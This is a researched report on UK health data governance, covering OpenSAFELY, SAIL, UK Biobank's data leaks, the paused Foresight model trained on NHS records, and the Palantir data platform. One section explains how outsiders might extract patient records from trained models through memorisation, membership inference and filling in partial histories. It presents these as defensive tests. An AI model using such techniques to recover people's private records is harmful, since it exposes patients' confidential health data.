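Checkers also look for graphs with a dot for every patient, a maximum age that belongs to one person, and error logs that accidentally include rows of records. The work is slow, and UK Biobank estimated that checking all its users' files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

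### OpenSAFELY

In most secure data environments, an approved researcher can see individual patients' coded records. OpenSAFELY removed the need for that access. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at Oxford, built it in spring 2020 with colleagues there and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They worked first with the GP software company TPP and later with its rival EMIS.

A researcher first writes code that defines the patients and the facts the study needs, such as the ages and prescriptions of adults with asthma. OpenSAFELY uses this code to generate dummy data, a set of invented patients with the same columns as the real records. The researcher writes and corrects the analysis on an ordinary computer using the dummy data, then stores the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and submits it to run on OpenSAFELY.

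OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code inside the data centre where TPP or EMIS already holds the GP records, and the researchers never browse those records. A public website logs each request, so anyone can see which projects have run code and when. According to OpenSAFELY's *Platform news*, the request pages also show how many steps of an analysis have succeeded or failed. Checkers inspect the results in a review tool called Airlock before release.

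OpenSAFELY's first large study, published in *Nature* in July 2020, covered about 17 million adults, of whom nearly 11,000 had died with COVID-19. It measured how the risk of death rose with age, deprivation and illnesses such as diabetes, and found higher risks among Black and South Asian people. With EMIS added, the platform covers nearly every GP practice in England, a larger scale than care.data's pathfinders attempted.

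Under this design, patients have to trust fewer people. No university receives a copy of the records, and if a researcher misuses the system, the code they ran is on record. The BMA and the RCGP, which had insisted on delaying GPDPR, supported OpenSAFELY. It used the same GP records that GPDPR would have used, which suggests that doctors objected to how GPDPR handled records rather than to research on them. But OpenSAFELY began in an emergency and studied only COVID-19 at first, which probably made it easier to accept. Most patients will also never read its logs and have to rely on someone else to do so.

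The platform depends on the companies that hold the records. In July 2024 OpenSAFELY (2024) told users that no new project analyses could run on the TPP side until some work with the company was finished. At the same time, it restricted the use of machine learning. It could not pay for the extra computing that some methods need, and it said that no team anywhere had yet solved the problem of safely checking certain machine learning outputs.

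### The Goldacre review

In February 2021 the government asked Goldacre to review how researchers and NHS analysts use health data. His report, *Better, Broader, Safer*, came out in April 2022 with 185 recommendations. He argued that the NHS should stop sending out large coded datasets, because replacing names with codes gives little protection to someone whose other details are known. He wanted a small number of well-built trusted research environments to become the normal way of working with patient records, because many small ones would spread scarce technical staff too thinly and create more places where something could go wrong.

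Goldacre also recommended that analysts share their code, so that others could check and reuse it, and that the NHS pay and train its data staff properly. He thought the approvals system wasted researchers' time without protecting patients much, because a team might need permission from several bodies that asked the same questions.

Goldacre was recommending OpenSAFELY, which his own team had built, so he had an interest in the outcome. But the case against releasing copies of records did not depend on OpenSAFELY, since Partridge had made much the same point in 2014.

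In June 2022 the government's data strategy, *Data saves lives*, made secure data environments the default for research on NHS data. NHS England set up a national environment, in which researchers later trained the Foresight model, and supported a network of regional ones. Goldacre's argument favoured fewer environments. The rules were still unfinished in June 2026, when UK Biobank was waiting for the Department of Health and Social Care to set out its requirements. UK Biobank expected to be ready for assessment by the end of 2027.

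### Wales's databank and its public panel

Swansea University has run the SAIL Databank, Wales's secure data environment, since 2007, long before England adopted the policy. Hospitals and GP practices that supply data split each file in two. They send the names and addresses to a separate NHS body, which replaces them with a code, and the clinical details to Swansea. SAIL then joins the two halves by the code, so its staff never hold a patient's name beside a diagnosis. Researchers work on the linked records remotely, and SAIL checks what they want to take out.

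GP practices choose whether to contribute to SAIL. Most do, but SAIL lacks the complete coverage that a legal order would give it. It has a Consumer Panel of members of the public, who discuss research proposals and advise on how to explain them. Members of the public also sit on the separate panel that reviews each application to use the data.

The arrangement meets several of Carter and colleagues' conditions for a social licence, especially two-way communication. SAIL has not faced the kind of opposition that stopped care.data, perhaps partly because few people in Wales have heard of it. Voluntary participation by GPs may matter as much as the panel. A Welsh practice that objects to a use of the data can decline to take part, while English practices facing an order under the 2012 Act could only comply or protest.

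### When the output is a trained model

A trained AI model is harder to check than a table of 20 numbers because it may contain millions or billions of numbers, none of which means much on its own. Some simpler models contain patients' records outright. A support vector machine, for example, keeps some of its training cases as reference points for sorting cases into groups, so anyone who receives the model also receives those records.

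Neural networks do not store records in this way, but they can memorise them. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, examine this risk in large models trained on patient data and then adapted to many tasks. They assess a leak by how much an outsider must already know about a patient to cause it, and by how much the model then reveals. In one of their invented scenarios, a company releases a model that generates brain scans. A user asks for a scan with no particular patient in mind and receives a near copy of a real patient's scan. In another, a hospital's writing assistant completes a sentence in one patient's notes with another patient's name.

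These scenarios show what could happen, but Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly measured how common or serious such leaks are. Researchers have recovered training images and passages of text from general-purpose models. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues tried something similar on a language model trained on American hospital notes, but their simple methods could not recover which patient had which condition to any useful degree. The model was small by today's standards, and they warned that better attacks might succeed.

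An environment can test a model in several ways before letting it out:

- Staff can generate a large number of outputs and search the training records for close matches. They have to do this inside the environment, because they need the original records. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that language models sometimes produce text identical to a document they never saw, so an output that looks like a real record proves nothing without the comparison.
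- They can test whether the model gives away who was in the training data. They show it some patients it trained on and some similar patients it did not. If it is noticeably more confident about the first group, an outsider could use the difference to work out whether a particular person was included. For a model trained at an HIV clinic, that alone would reveal a diagnosis.
- They can give the model part of a patient's history, such as two diagnoses and a date, and see whether it fills in the rest correctly. Patients with rare conditions need the most attention, because the model has few similar cases to blend them with.

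Passing a privacy test shows only that the testers' attacks failed, and nobody can recall a released model if a better attack appears later. Developers can reduce the risk that a model reveals patient data by training it with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient has much effect on the result. The noise makes the model less accurate, often most of all for rare cases.

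medConfidential would avoid the problem by keeping the model where it was trained. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group argues that researchers can test a model for safety inside the environment and export what they learn from it. They might report that a drug works better for certain patients, which other scientists can check and challenge. This would suit a good deal of research. It would not suit a tool that has to predict which patient on a ward will deteriorate tonight, because the hospital needs the model itself, or at least a secure way to send questions to it.

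### UK Biobank and its volunteers

UK Biobank had the consent that care.data and GPDPR lacked. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers, who answered questions about their lives, gave samples and allowed the charity to follow their NHS records. They agreed that researchers at universities or companies in any country could use the data for health research in the public interest.

From 2012 UK Biobank sent approved researchers coded copies of its data. It considered this consistent with the Five Safes, but it interpreted two of them loosely. It relied on a contract to provide a safe setting, requiring institutions to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended, and it reviewed researchers' publications to check that outputs were safe. The charity says it did this because the software behind today's secure environments did not exist in 2012. SAIL was already operating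 by then, though for a much smaller population and far fewer users.

Some users of UK Biobank's data surprised its volunteers. Rocher and Morley recount in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained the data. In 2025 intelligence officials raised concerns that one in five successful applications for the data came from China. Newspapers also reported that insurers had used it. UK Biobank responded to the report about the pseudoscience group in *A message to our participants* (2024) by pointing to its vetting and contracts. It also told volunteers that researchers would "no longer download de-identified data" because they would work on a secure platform.

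Under the terms of the consent form, a Chinese hospital or a drug company had as much right to apply as a British university, though many volunteers had probably not pictured either when they signed. Rocher and Morley cite researchers who argue that the charity's leaflets and forms left people unaware of the risks. Consent given in 2008 does not necessarily satisfy the National Data Guardian's "no surprises" principle.

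### Copies online

In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly posted UK Biobank data on GitHub by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some had uploaded the data along with it. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 volunteers. UK Biobank, a charity, had issued at least 80 legal notices to have material removed. It stressed that the files contained no names and that, as far as it knew, nobody had identified a volunteer against their will. With one volunteer's cooperation, the newspaper had found that person's record using two easily known facts.

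That month medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". The complaint was right. The platform had blocked downloads of the original data files since August 2024, but users could still download their results, and nobody checked that these files were results. A user could alter a table of volunteers' records, save it as a new file and download it.

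On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's own monitoring had missed the listings. Staff found three that appeared to offer volunteers' records, one of them for all 500,000 people. They traced the data to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers reported that someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. The third case remains unexplained, partly because UK Biobank depended on the institutions' own accounts. Alibaba removed the listings, and the charity believes that nobody bought anything.

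Ministers told the Commons about the listings on 23 April, and UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers the same day at the government's request. Rory Collins, the chief executive, apologised to the volunteers in *A message to our participants*. He promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring until an automatic checking system was ready. The charity did not finish writing to volunteers individually until 7 May. Many had already learned of the breach from the news, and these delays angered them more than anything else.

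### What the charity changed

The board set up a committee to investigate, and the charity accepted all nine of its recommendations. The charity will tell its board about serious incidents within 24 hours, create its own security team and have outsiders review its security and its procedures for approving researchers. It will also pay for research on whether newer AI models make it easier to identify people. The committee thought there was "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' data to reproduce that data.

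The investigation was candid about these failures but not very independent. All five members already served on UK Biobank's committees. Its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. It did take advice from an outside risk expert.

The hardest recommendation to carry out concerns copies that researchers already have. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the platform became the default, and around 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it after their contracts ended. UK Biobank can audit them, but an audit cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. Partridge faced the same problem in 2014, on a smaller scale and in far fewer countries.

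The most important change is an output check. The government and NHS England had already agreed with the charity in 2025 that it would need one before offering GP records on the platform. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that keeping volunteers' records on the platform mattered most, because the old system was "built on trust" in researchers. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight must continue after a researcher is approved, for as long as anyone is using the data.

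Few volunteers left UK Biobank. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700. The earlier reports about Chinese researchers had led 166 people to leave. UK Biobank's participants were committed volunteers, so they were probably more forgiving than patients whose records the NHS would have collected by default. According to medConfidential, those who wanted to leave also had to email the charity for a withdrawal form and supply an identification number that they might have received 20 years earlier. Withdrawing could not retrieve any copies of their data already in circulation.

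A security fault closed the platform. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* made reopening conditional on approval from the government and the bodies that supply UK Biobank's health records, assurance from outside experts, and proof that each institution had deleted old data. The platform would therefore have stayed closed until those conditions were met even if volunteers had not lost trust.

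The reopening date kept slipping. In April the charity expected to reopen in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, manual checks of results later in the year and automatic checks by early 2027. In mid-September researchers were still waiting. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security company had approved the platform and that the charity now needed the consent of the government and the data suppliers, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester has invited its UK Biobank users to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be allowed to take off the platform (University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026)).

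## Foresight, the model trained on England's records, 2022 to 2026

From 2023, researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained an AI model called Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment. They used GP records that NHS Digital had collected during the pandemic, linked to hospital data. Unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, who had agreed to research before anyone used their data, these patients were not asked. The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025. NHS England paused it on 29 May, after GPs' representatives objected, and it has not resumed.

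### Predicting the next event

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as the language models behind chatbots train by predicting the next word in a text. The researchers write the history as a list of codes in date order, such as *woman, aged 61, high blood pressure, ramipril, raised creatinine, chronic kidney disease*. Each code is a token, the unit the model processes.

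Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2022), in *Foresight*, described the original design. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which takes account of all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. At each point in the list it gives every code in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

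L = Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(wᵢⱼ | wᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, …, wᵢ,₀)

Here wᵢⱼ is event number j in the history of patient i. For every event in every history, the software takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave that event, given everything before it, and adds up the results. If the model gave chronic kidney disease a probability of 0.01 in the example above, that event adds −4.6 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.1, the event adds −2.3, and the total improves.

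To forecast, the model picks a next event at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats. Each run produces one possible future for the patient. If 80 of 1,000 runs include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8%. The researchers' slides for a 2025 conference, *UK AI 2025* (2025), list preventive care, forecasts of demand on services and simulated clinical trials as possible uses. The model can answer questions about any condition in its vocabulary without separate training for each, which makes it useful but also made it hard to describe as a COVID-19 project.

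### The London version

Kraljevic and colleagues trained the first version of Foresight on hospital records. They wanted doctors' written notes as well as the codes because they estimated that about 80% of patient data is in free text. They collected 18.4 million documents about 1.46 million patients from King's College Hospital, and 15 million about 27,929 people with serious mental illness from the South London and Maudsley trust. They also added a public American dataset on intensive care patients.

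A program called MedCAT searched the notes for illnesses, drugs, findings and procedures and matched them to SNOMED, the NHS's dictionary of clinical terms. It had to ignore phrases such as "no sign of pneumonia" and the illnesses of a patient's relatives. To reduce mistakes, the team kept a term only if it appeared at least twice in a patient's record. They also dropped any term with fewer than 100 mentions in the whole dataset, because a rare term might identify someone. This left 811,336 patients. The team trained the model on 95% of them and tested it on the rest.

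Doctors may diagnose a condition late or enter it out of order, so a correct forecast may not match the next entry in the record. The team therefore counted a forecast as correct if the predicted event appeared within a set period, such as 30 days or a year. The main results are the share of forecasts in which at least one of the model's top ten predictions was correct.

| Hospital data | Patients | Next disorder | Next event of any kind |
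|---|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 747,495 | 68% | 80% |
| South London and Maudsley | 23,065 | 76% | 81% |
| American intensive care | 40,776 | 88% | 91% |

The test was lenient because it allowed the model ten guesses. The model was also much better at predicting conditions that a patient had already had than new ones, although predictions of new conditions would be more useful to doctors. Five clinicians then examined its forecasts for 34 invented patients and judged the top disorder relevant in 97% of cases, though a relevant suggestion is not necessarily correct. Kraljevic and colleagues said that nobody should use this version to make decisions about patients, because it had learned what doctors did in the past, including practices that guidelines no longer recommend.

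The first version of Foresight used the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the team removed about half of the initial 1.5 million patients when it cleaned the data. Press reports have confused some of these details. DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, wrote that this version used GPT-3 and the data of 1.5 million patients.

The London project caused no comparable dispute. A research ethics committee had approved the use of the King's records, and a patient-led committee had reviewed the extraction of codes from the notes, with oversight from a Caldicott Guardian, the person responsible for confidentiality in an NHS organisation. The team put the trained model on a public website where anyone could enter details of an invented patient and see the forecast.

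### From two trusts to 57 million people

The national version was trained on records that the NHS had already coded, so it did not need to process doctors' notes. It used Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets others download. McCool's *UK researchers to train generative model on 57 million health records* reports that the data contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events for each of 57 million people. The data included hospital admissions, emergency visits, COVID-19 vaccinations and the GP records in GDPPR, the collection that NHS Digital had set up in 2020 for COVID-19 work.

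The researchers wanted everyone's records because an AI system can predict a condition only if its training data includes it. In Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, they said that national data would represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. This argument is strong because a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about seven of the King's patients but in about 570 people across England.

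The researchers planned to test the model on direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes. The project was officially titled "Foresight: a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* likewise describes a system to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic".

### Who approved it

NHS England's independent data advisers never reviewed Foresight as a project. The project relied on a 2020 agreement between NHS Digital and a group of universities for research on COVID-19 and heart disease. HDR UK led the group through a centre named after the British Heart Foundation.

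In *Medical Records*, health minister Merron (2025) told the House of Lords on 30 June 2025 that NHS Digital's independent advisers had reviewed the agreement on eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022. The Professional Advisory Group, through which the BMA and the RCGP comment on uses of GDPPR, had considered it in June 2020 and July 2021. The agreement let the universities approve individual projects through an oversight committee that included someone from NHS Digital and later NHS England, and the advisers did not see those projects.

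Merron listed 71 of them. Most have a plausible connection with the pandemic, such as a study of vaccination and blood clots, but others have a weaker one. One concerned steroid use in two rare blood vessel diseases, and another simulated a method of finding patients for a diabetes trial in the "Covid era". The title of a project on regional inequalities in heart disease did not mention COVID-19. By the time the Foresight team applied, the committee was used to interpreting the purpose broadly.

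According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, NHS England said on its website that the Professional Advisory Group reviewed any application that included GP data. Foresight did not appear in the register of data uses, where patients could look up what happened to their records. It appeared on the website of HDR UK's centre, which few patients would have known to check.

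On 5 June 2025, a week after the pause, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) considered an application to study deaths among former professional footballers. The group thought the work valuable but did not support the application. It asked whether the researchers could use statistics instead of linked records, and wanted the players to receive a leaflet and a chance to opt out before any data was transferred. The group had raised none of these questions about Foresight, which used the records of nearly the whole population.

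### Why the national opt-out did not apply

Uses for COVID-19 were exempt from the national data opt-out, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for real pandemic work. It argues that the exemption ends when that purpose does, so if Foresight was not a COVID-19 project, NHS England had no good reason to ignore the wishes of the more than three million people who had opted out. GDPPR already excluded the records of patients with Type 1 opt-outs.

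NHS England had a second ground for not applying the opt-out, which does not cover data that NHS England treats as anonymous. It had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. medConfidential replies that ICO guidance classes coded data as personal data. It gives the example of a woman with three children, whose record still contains the dates she gave birth. Probably no one else has the same three dates, so anyone who knows them could find her record and read every other diagnosis under the same code.

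A researcher in the secure environment would have to break the rules to do this. The example shows that the data were personal, which matters legally, but not that patients were in much danger. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was still wrong to call the data "anonymised" in the announcement.

### Taking one patient out of a trained model

A patient who objects after training has little chance of getting her record out of the model. NHS England can delete her rows from the dataset, but the model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which the software adjusts slightly after each batch of histories. Each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so her history also affected all the later adjustments, and nobody can work out its total effect and subtract it.

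The only certain remedy for a patient who objects is to retrain the model without her records. Training on 10 billion events takes a lot of computing power, so retraining after each objection would be impractical. A developer could instead collect objections and retrain once a year.

Developers can also plan for removal before training. They might divide patients into 100 groups, train a smaller model on each and average the forecasts, so that removing one person means retraining only one small model. But each small model would be trained on only a hundredth of the patients, and it would do worst on rare diseases, which were the reason for using national data. Another approach is to train the existing model further to remove one person's influence. This is much quicker, but it is difficult to prove that it has worked.

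Data protection law gives little help to a patient who wants her data erased, because the right to erasure has exceptions for public tasks and for research that erasure would seriously impair. This matters in practice because a large model can memorise parts of its training data. medConfidential complained that the Foresight team had not worked out how to show that the model contained no personal data.

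A patient who opts out of an ordinary study late can at least stay out of the next analysis. But when a model is trained on her records, most of the decisions that affect her are made before training begins, so someone other than the researchers has to check them by then.

### From the announcement to the pause

The universities presented Foresight as a breakthrough. King's College London said in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) that the model could find opportunities for early treatment that might save lives. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that works with King's, stressed that the model and the data "remain under strict NHS control".

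Accounts differ on how clearly the announcement limited the project to COVID-19. medConfidential says that the press briefing barely mentioned the limit and that the organisations edited their web pages after the controversy began. Digital Health reported in May that the pilot was restricted to COVID-19 research, so some journalists knew. But most of the benefits described in the publicity, such as predicting heart attacks and moving the NHS towards prevention, were not specific to COVID-19.

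Doctors' leaders learned about the project from the publicity. Later that month the joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP wrote to NHS England questioning whether Foresight was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, which summarises a report by HSJ. The committee's chairs had asked for the central collection of GP data in 2020. The committee now wanted NHS England to stop the processing while it established the facts, and to refer itself to the ICO.

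News emerged in early June that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that the pandemic data was being used to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in RCGP (2025) that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody used the data "beyond its scope". The story reached the national press on 8 June with Ball (2025), *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, in the Observer.

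Hawthorne's point about controllers is only partly right, because NHS England controls the copies of records that practices sent for GDPPR. GPs therefore had no legal right to decide what happened to those copies. They had only NHS Digital's 2020 promise to consult the BMA and the RCGP.

NHS England defended the project while pausing it, telling Pulse that patient privacy was "central to this project" and that it had strict controls. It also pointed out that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data agreement, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. But the group had last discussed the agreement in July 2021, before work on the national model began.

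NHS England then went further than the GPs had asked. According to medConfidential, the advisory group's minutes for 5 June record a decision to end the universities' power to approve their own projects. A week later the group examined the projects that the universities had approved but not yet begun, and did not support most of them. This is the best evidence that the oversight committee had been more lenient than NHS England's ordinary process. It is weaker evidence about Foresight, which was not one of those projects.

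### The complaints and the ICO

medConfidential sent the ICO an eleven-page complaint on 6 July 2025, after the BMA had already complained. The group argued that HDR UK had acted as an unrestricted controller of other people's records. It also argued that the data protection officer's review was too narrow, since NHS England was examining its own decisions, and objected to the use of a COVID-19 approval from 2020 to build a general AI model from 2023. It said the researchers could have done the project safely if they had followed the agreed process, and did not think the project was wrong in itself.

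Little of what happened next is public. In September 2025 someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, and the ICO withheld part of it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). Neither the ICO nor NHS England appears to have published a decision.

The fullest account of the outcome is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, which was one of the complainants and so is not a neutral source. It says that HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO agreed that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, so the complaint against HDR UK failed. The ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that it was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's word that it was.

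If this account is accurate, the ICO did not examine the question of purpose very closely. Its finding on who was in control is also difficult to reconcile with the minister's answer. Merron said that the agreement, which was with the universities, allowed "the data controllers under that agreement" to approve projects. NHS England had a representative on the committee, so it had some part in the decisions but did not make all of them. The minister, HDR UK and medConfidential each gave a different account of who had decided to train an AI model on patients' records.

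### A preprint without results

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, about the national model, which they call Foresight-E. According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, when NHS England cut off access the team had trained several versions, including one on the full training set. They had also generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes for the patients kept back for testing, and had begun to calculate how accurate these were.

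The preprint describes this work but gives no figures for the model's accuracy. The scores were still in the secure environment, and medConfidential quotes the researchers as saying that they had "not yet" asked the staff who check outputs to release them. The only published evidence of how well Foresight works is therefore still the London study, which used different records and a different model.

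medConfidential asks how the 2025 publicity could have described the model's success when nobody outside the environment had seen a result. In medConfidential's view the researchers must produce checked results, admit that the press release had no basis, or admit that they ignored the rules on outputs. That is too harsh on the press release, which mostly described what the model "could" do and said that training was still under way. It is a fair criticism of NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". No checked result supports that claim.

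The group has also found that the preprint's list of datasets omits one that NHS England built during the pandemic to improve its ethnicity records, although the researchers had emphasised that the model would represent the whole population. GP and hospital records also contain ethnicity codes, so the omission does not show that the team ignored ethnicity, but a reviewer could reasonably ask about it.

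The preprint credits Cathie Sudlow, formerly HDR UK's chief scientist, with coordinating approvals, and directs data requests to HDR UK first. medConfidential takes this as proof that HDR UK was a controller and misled the ICO. Being the first contact for data requests is weak evidence of that, since an organisation can handle applications on behalf of the body that decides them. The researchers now say that using such a model will need "transparent governance" and "sustained public and professional engagement".

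### Data gathered for another purpose

Defenders of Foresight can make a good case for reusing the pandemic data. Most of the harm in earlier scandals came from copies of data. Foresight involved no copies, and both the records and the model stayed in an NHS system. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called privacy in medical AI models an "unsolved scientific problem" and thought the NHS should keep such models under strict control, which it was doing. Asking 57 million people for consent was impossible, and a model built only from volunteers would have learned least about the people medicine already serves badly. The defenders can also point to data protection law, which generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data.

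Foresight's defenders can also argue that the pandemic affected almost every part of medicine. Officials had included the indirect effects of COVID-19 in GDPPR's purposes, and studying those effects means looking at cancer, heart disease and mental illness too.

The critics' case depends on the promise made in 2020. GPs agreed to the collection because it was for COVID-19 and because their representatives would have a say in each use. The exception that set aside the national opt-out was also limited to COVID-19. If officials can widen that purpose afterwards, GPs have a reason to refuse in the next emergency, when a delay of weeks could lead to deaths.

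The disagreement is about whether a purpose limits the question a researcher asks or the thing he builds. A study of heart attacks after COVID-19 produces a table that answers one question. Foresight can forecast any outcome in its vocabulary, so a team that trains it to answer a question about COVID-19 has also built a tool for forecasting all the others. Its defenders could reply that NHS England holds the model and can refuse to run it for other purposes, which would be a safeguard if NHS England kept to it. But the announcement already promoted the model's general uses, which made it hard to believe that the restriction would last.

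The government's 2026 directions on consented research loosened the rules on the pandemic data, but they would not cover Foresight, which had nobody's consent.

### Law, purpose or consultation

No regulator has publicly found that the training of Foresight was unlawful. Whether it was lawful depends partly on its purpose, because NHS England could lawfully share GDPPR data only for COVID-19 work. The ICO seems to have accepted that the training was COVID-19 work, though without much independent checking. A court might disagree, but no one has brought a case.

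Reasonable people who knew all the facts could disagree about whether there was a breach of purpose. The project's title, its planned tests and the broad wording of GDPPR's purposes support the researchers, and several projects with weaker links to the pandemic were still running when Merron published her list. The model's size and generality, and the way the universities promoted it, count against them.

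The failure to consult is much clearer. The GPs' group had a right to comment on uses of the data but did not see this one, and NHS England did not dispute that when the minister answered in Parliament. This failure also stopped the project. The law, the money and the computers were all in place, but the committee's letter led to a pause within a month of the announcement. The profession's lack of acceptance held the project back, as it had GPDPR, although this time the doctors were objecting to a use of data they had already handed over.

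The model's purpose also mattered. Doctors had not protested about the other 70 projects that skipped the same group, which suggests they objected to Foresight partly because it was a general AI model. If the use had been plainly about COVID-19, few GPs would have minded hearing of it late. But the procedure still mattered more, because the group existed to settle doubtful cases and this was one. Had its members seen the plan in 2023, they could have refused it, or asked for a published limit on the model's uses and a chance for patients to opt out before training began. Either would have been far less of a setback for the researchers than losing access to a finished model.

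The experience of the consortium's other projects supports this view. They went to NHS England's advisers after the pause. Most had to improve their applications, and eight seem to have satisfied the advisers on the second attempt. The advisers warned NHS England to check that any later changes stayed within the COVID-19 directions. medConfidential says that HDR UK has never submitted Foresight for the same review. The trained model was in a locked folder in the secure environment when the group wrote its complaint in July 2025, and the project's official status is still "paused".

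## The Federated Data Platform, 2023 to 2026

NHS England awarded the contract for the Federated Data Platform (FDP) in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir, whose software was already running the COVID-19 Data Store. The FDP has faced three years of objections from doctors, campaigners and two committees of MPs, but most of England's acute hospital trusts now use it, whereas objections from doctors' leaders stopped Foresight within a month of its announcement. On 16 November 2026 ministers extended the FDP contract by two years and promised a new tender.

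### Local copies and a national one

A hospital may keep its waiting list, theatre bookings and bed records in separate systems. A manager trying to fill an empty operating slot has to search several of them and often works from a spreadsheet. The FDP connects to these systems and shows their data together. Staff can use it to see which patients are ready to go home, or which cancer patients are still waiting for a test. It does not replace the hospital's patient record.

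Each trust that joins has its own copy of the platform, called an instance, as does each integrated care board (ICB), the body that plans and pays for health services in an area. The trust or board is the data controller for its instance and decides who can use it. Powell (2026) explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the platform does not copy everyone's data into one central database. NHS England runs a separate national instance for planning.

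Some identifiable records reach NHS England, although official descriptions usually say, and Powell repeats, that local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally. The identifiable records arrive in an area called the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), where engineers organise them and remove the identifying details before passing them to the part of the platform that planners use. According to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NDIT holds only a few datasets, such as cancer waiting times and records from virtual wards, whose patients stay at home while hospital staff monitor them.

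| Part of the platform | Form of the data | Data controller |
|---|---|---|
| Local instance | Identifiable where staff need it for care | The trust or ICB |
| NDIT | Identifiable on arrival, then de-identified | NHS England |
| National planning area | De-identified | NHS England |

Palantir is a processor in all three.

### Three years committed, four optional

The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years and pays for up to 240 NHS organisations to use the platform. Computer Weekly has put the value at £480 million with extensions, but Parliament and most of the press use £330 million. Palantir's partners are the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation.

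NHS England's *Contract explainer* stresses that it committed to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027. NHS England could then extend the contract by two years, followed by two one-year extensions, up to March 2031. People often call the 2027 date a break clause. At a Health and Social Care Committee hearing on 16 June (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Labour MP Ben Coleman argued that it was really a choice about whether to extend, and the minister agreed. Officials said they would still have to give Palantir 90 days' notice, in December 2026, if they did not want to continue.

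The contract allows Palantir to use NHS data only to provide the service. The company may not sell the data, even in anonymous form, or use it to train an AI model to develop its own products. The platform does include AI tools, as the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in August.

### The supplier's politics and other clients

Three months before the award, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, published advice to NHS England on how to win public support for the platform. Drawing on research into public attitudes, she listed six conditions under which people generally accept a company's involvement with NHS data:

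- The NHS communicates honestly and openly.
- It explains why it needs a company.
- The company can show that it is trustworthy.
- The NHS or society benefits.
- That benefit is larger than the company's.
- Safeguards prevent misuse.

Most of the research concerned companies that wanted data for their own projects, so it applies only partly to a software supplier. The third condition was always going to be the hardest for Palantir to meet. The company works for the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military, and its co-founder Peter Thiel has been openly hostile to the NHS. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee saw "a clear mismatch with UK values", as quoted in Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, has said that its technology helped to find hostages in Gaza and that nobody used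 it for military targeting.

None of this is evidence that Palantir has misused patient records. Some patients fear that their details could reach immigration officials, but NHS England told one of its advisory groups in February 2026 that the platform's products do not process immigration or residency status (*Transformation Check and Challenge Group*, 2026). The immigration searches that Partridge counted went through an NHS body, not a contractor.

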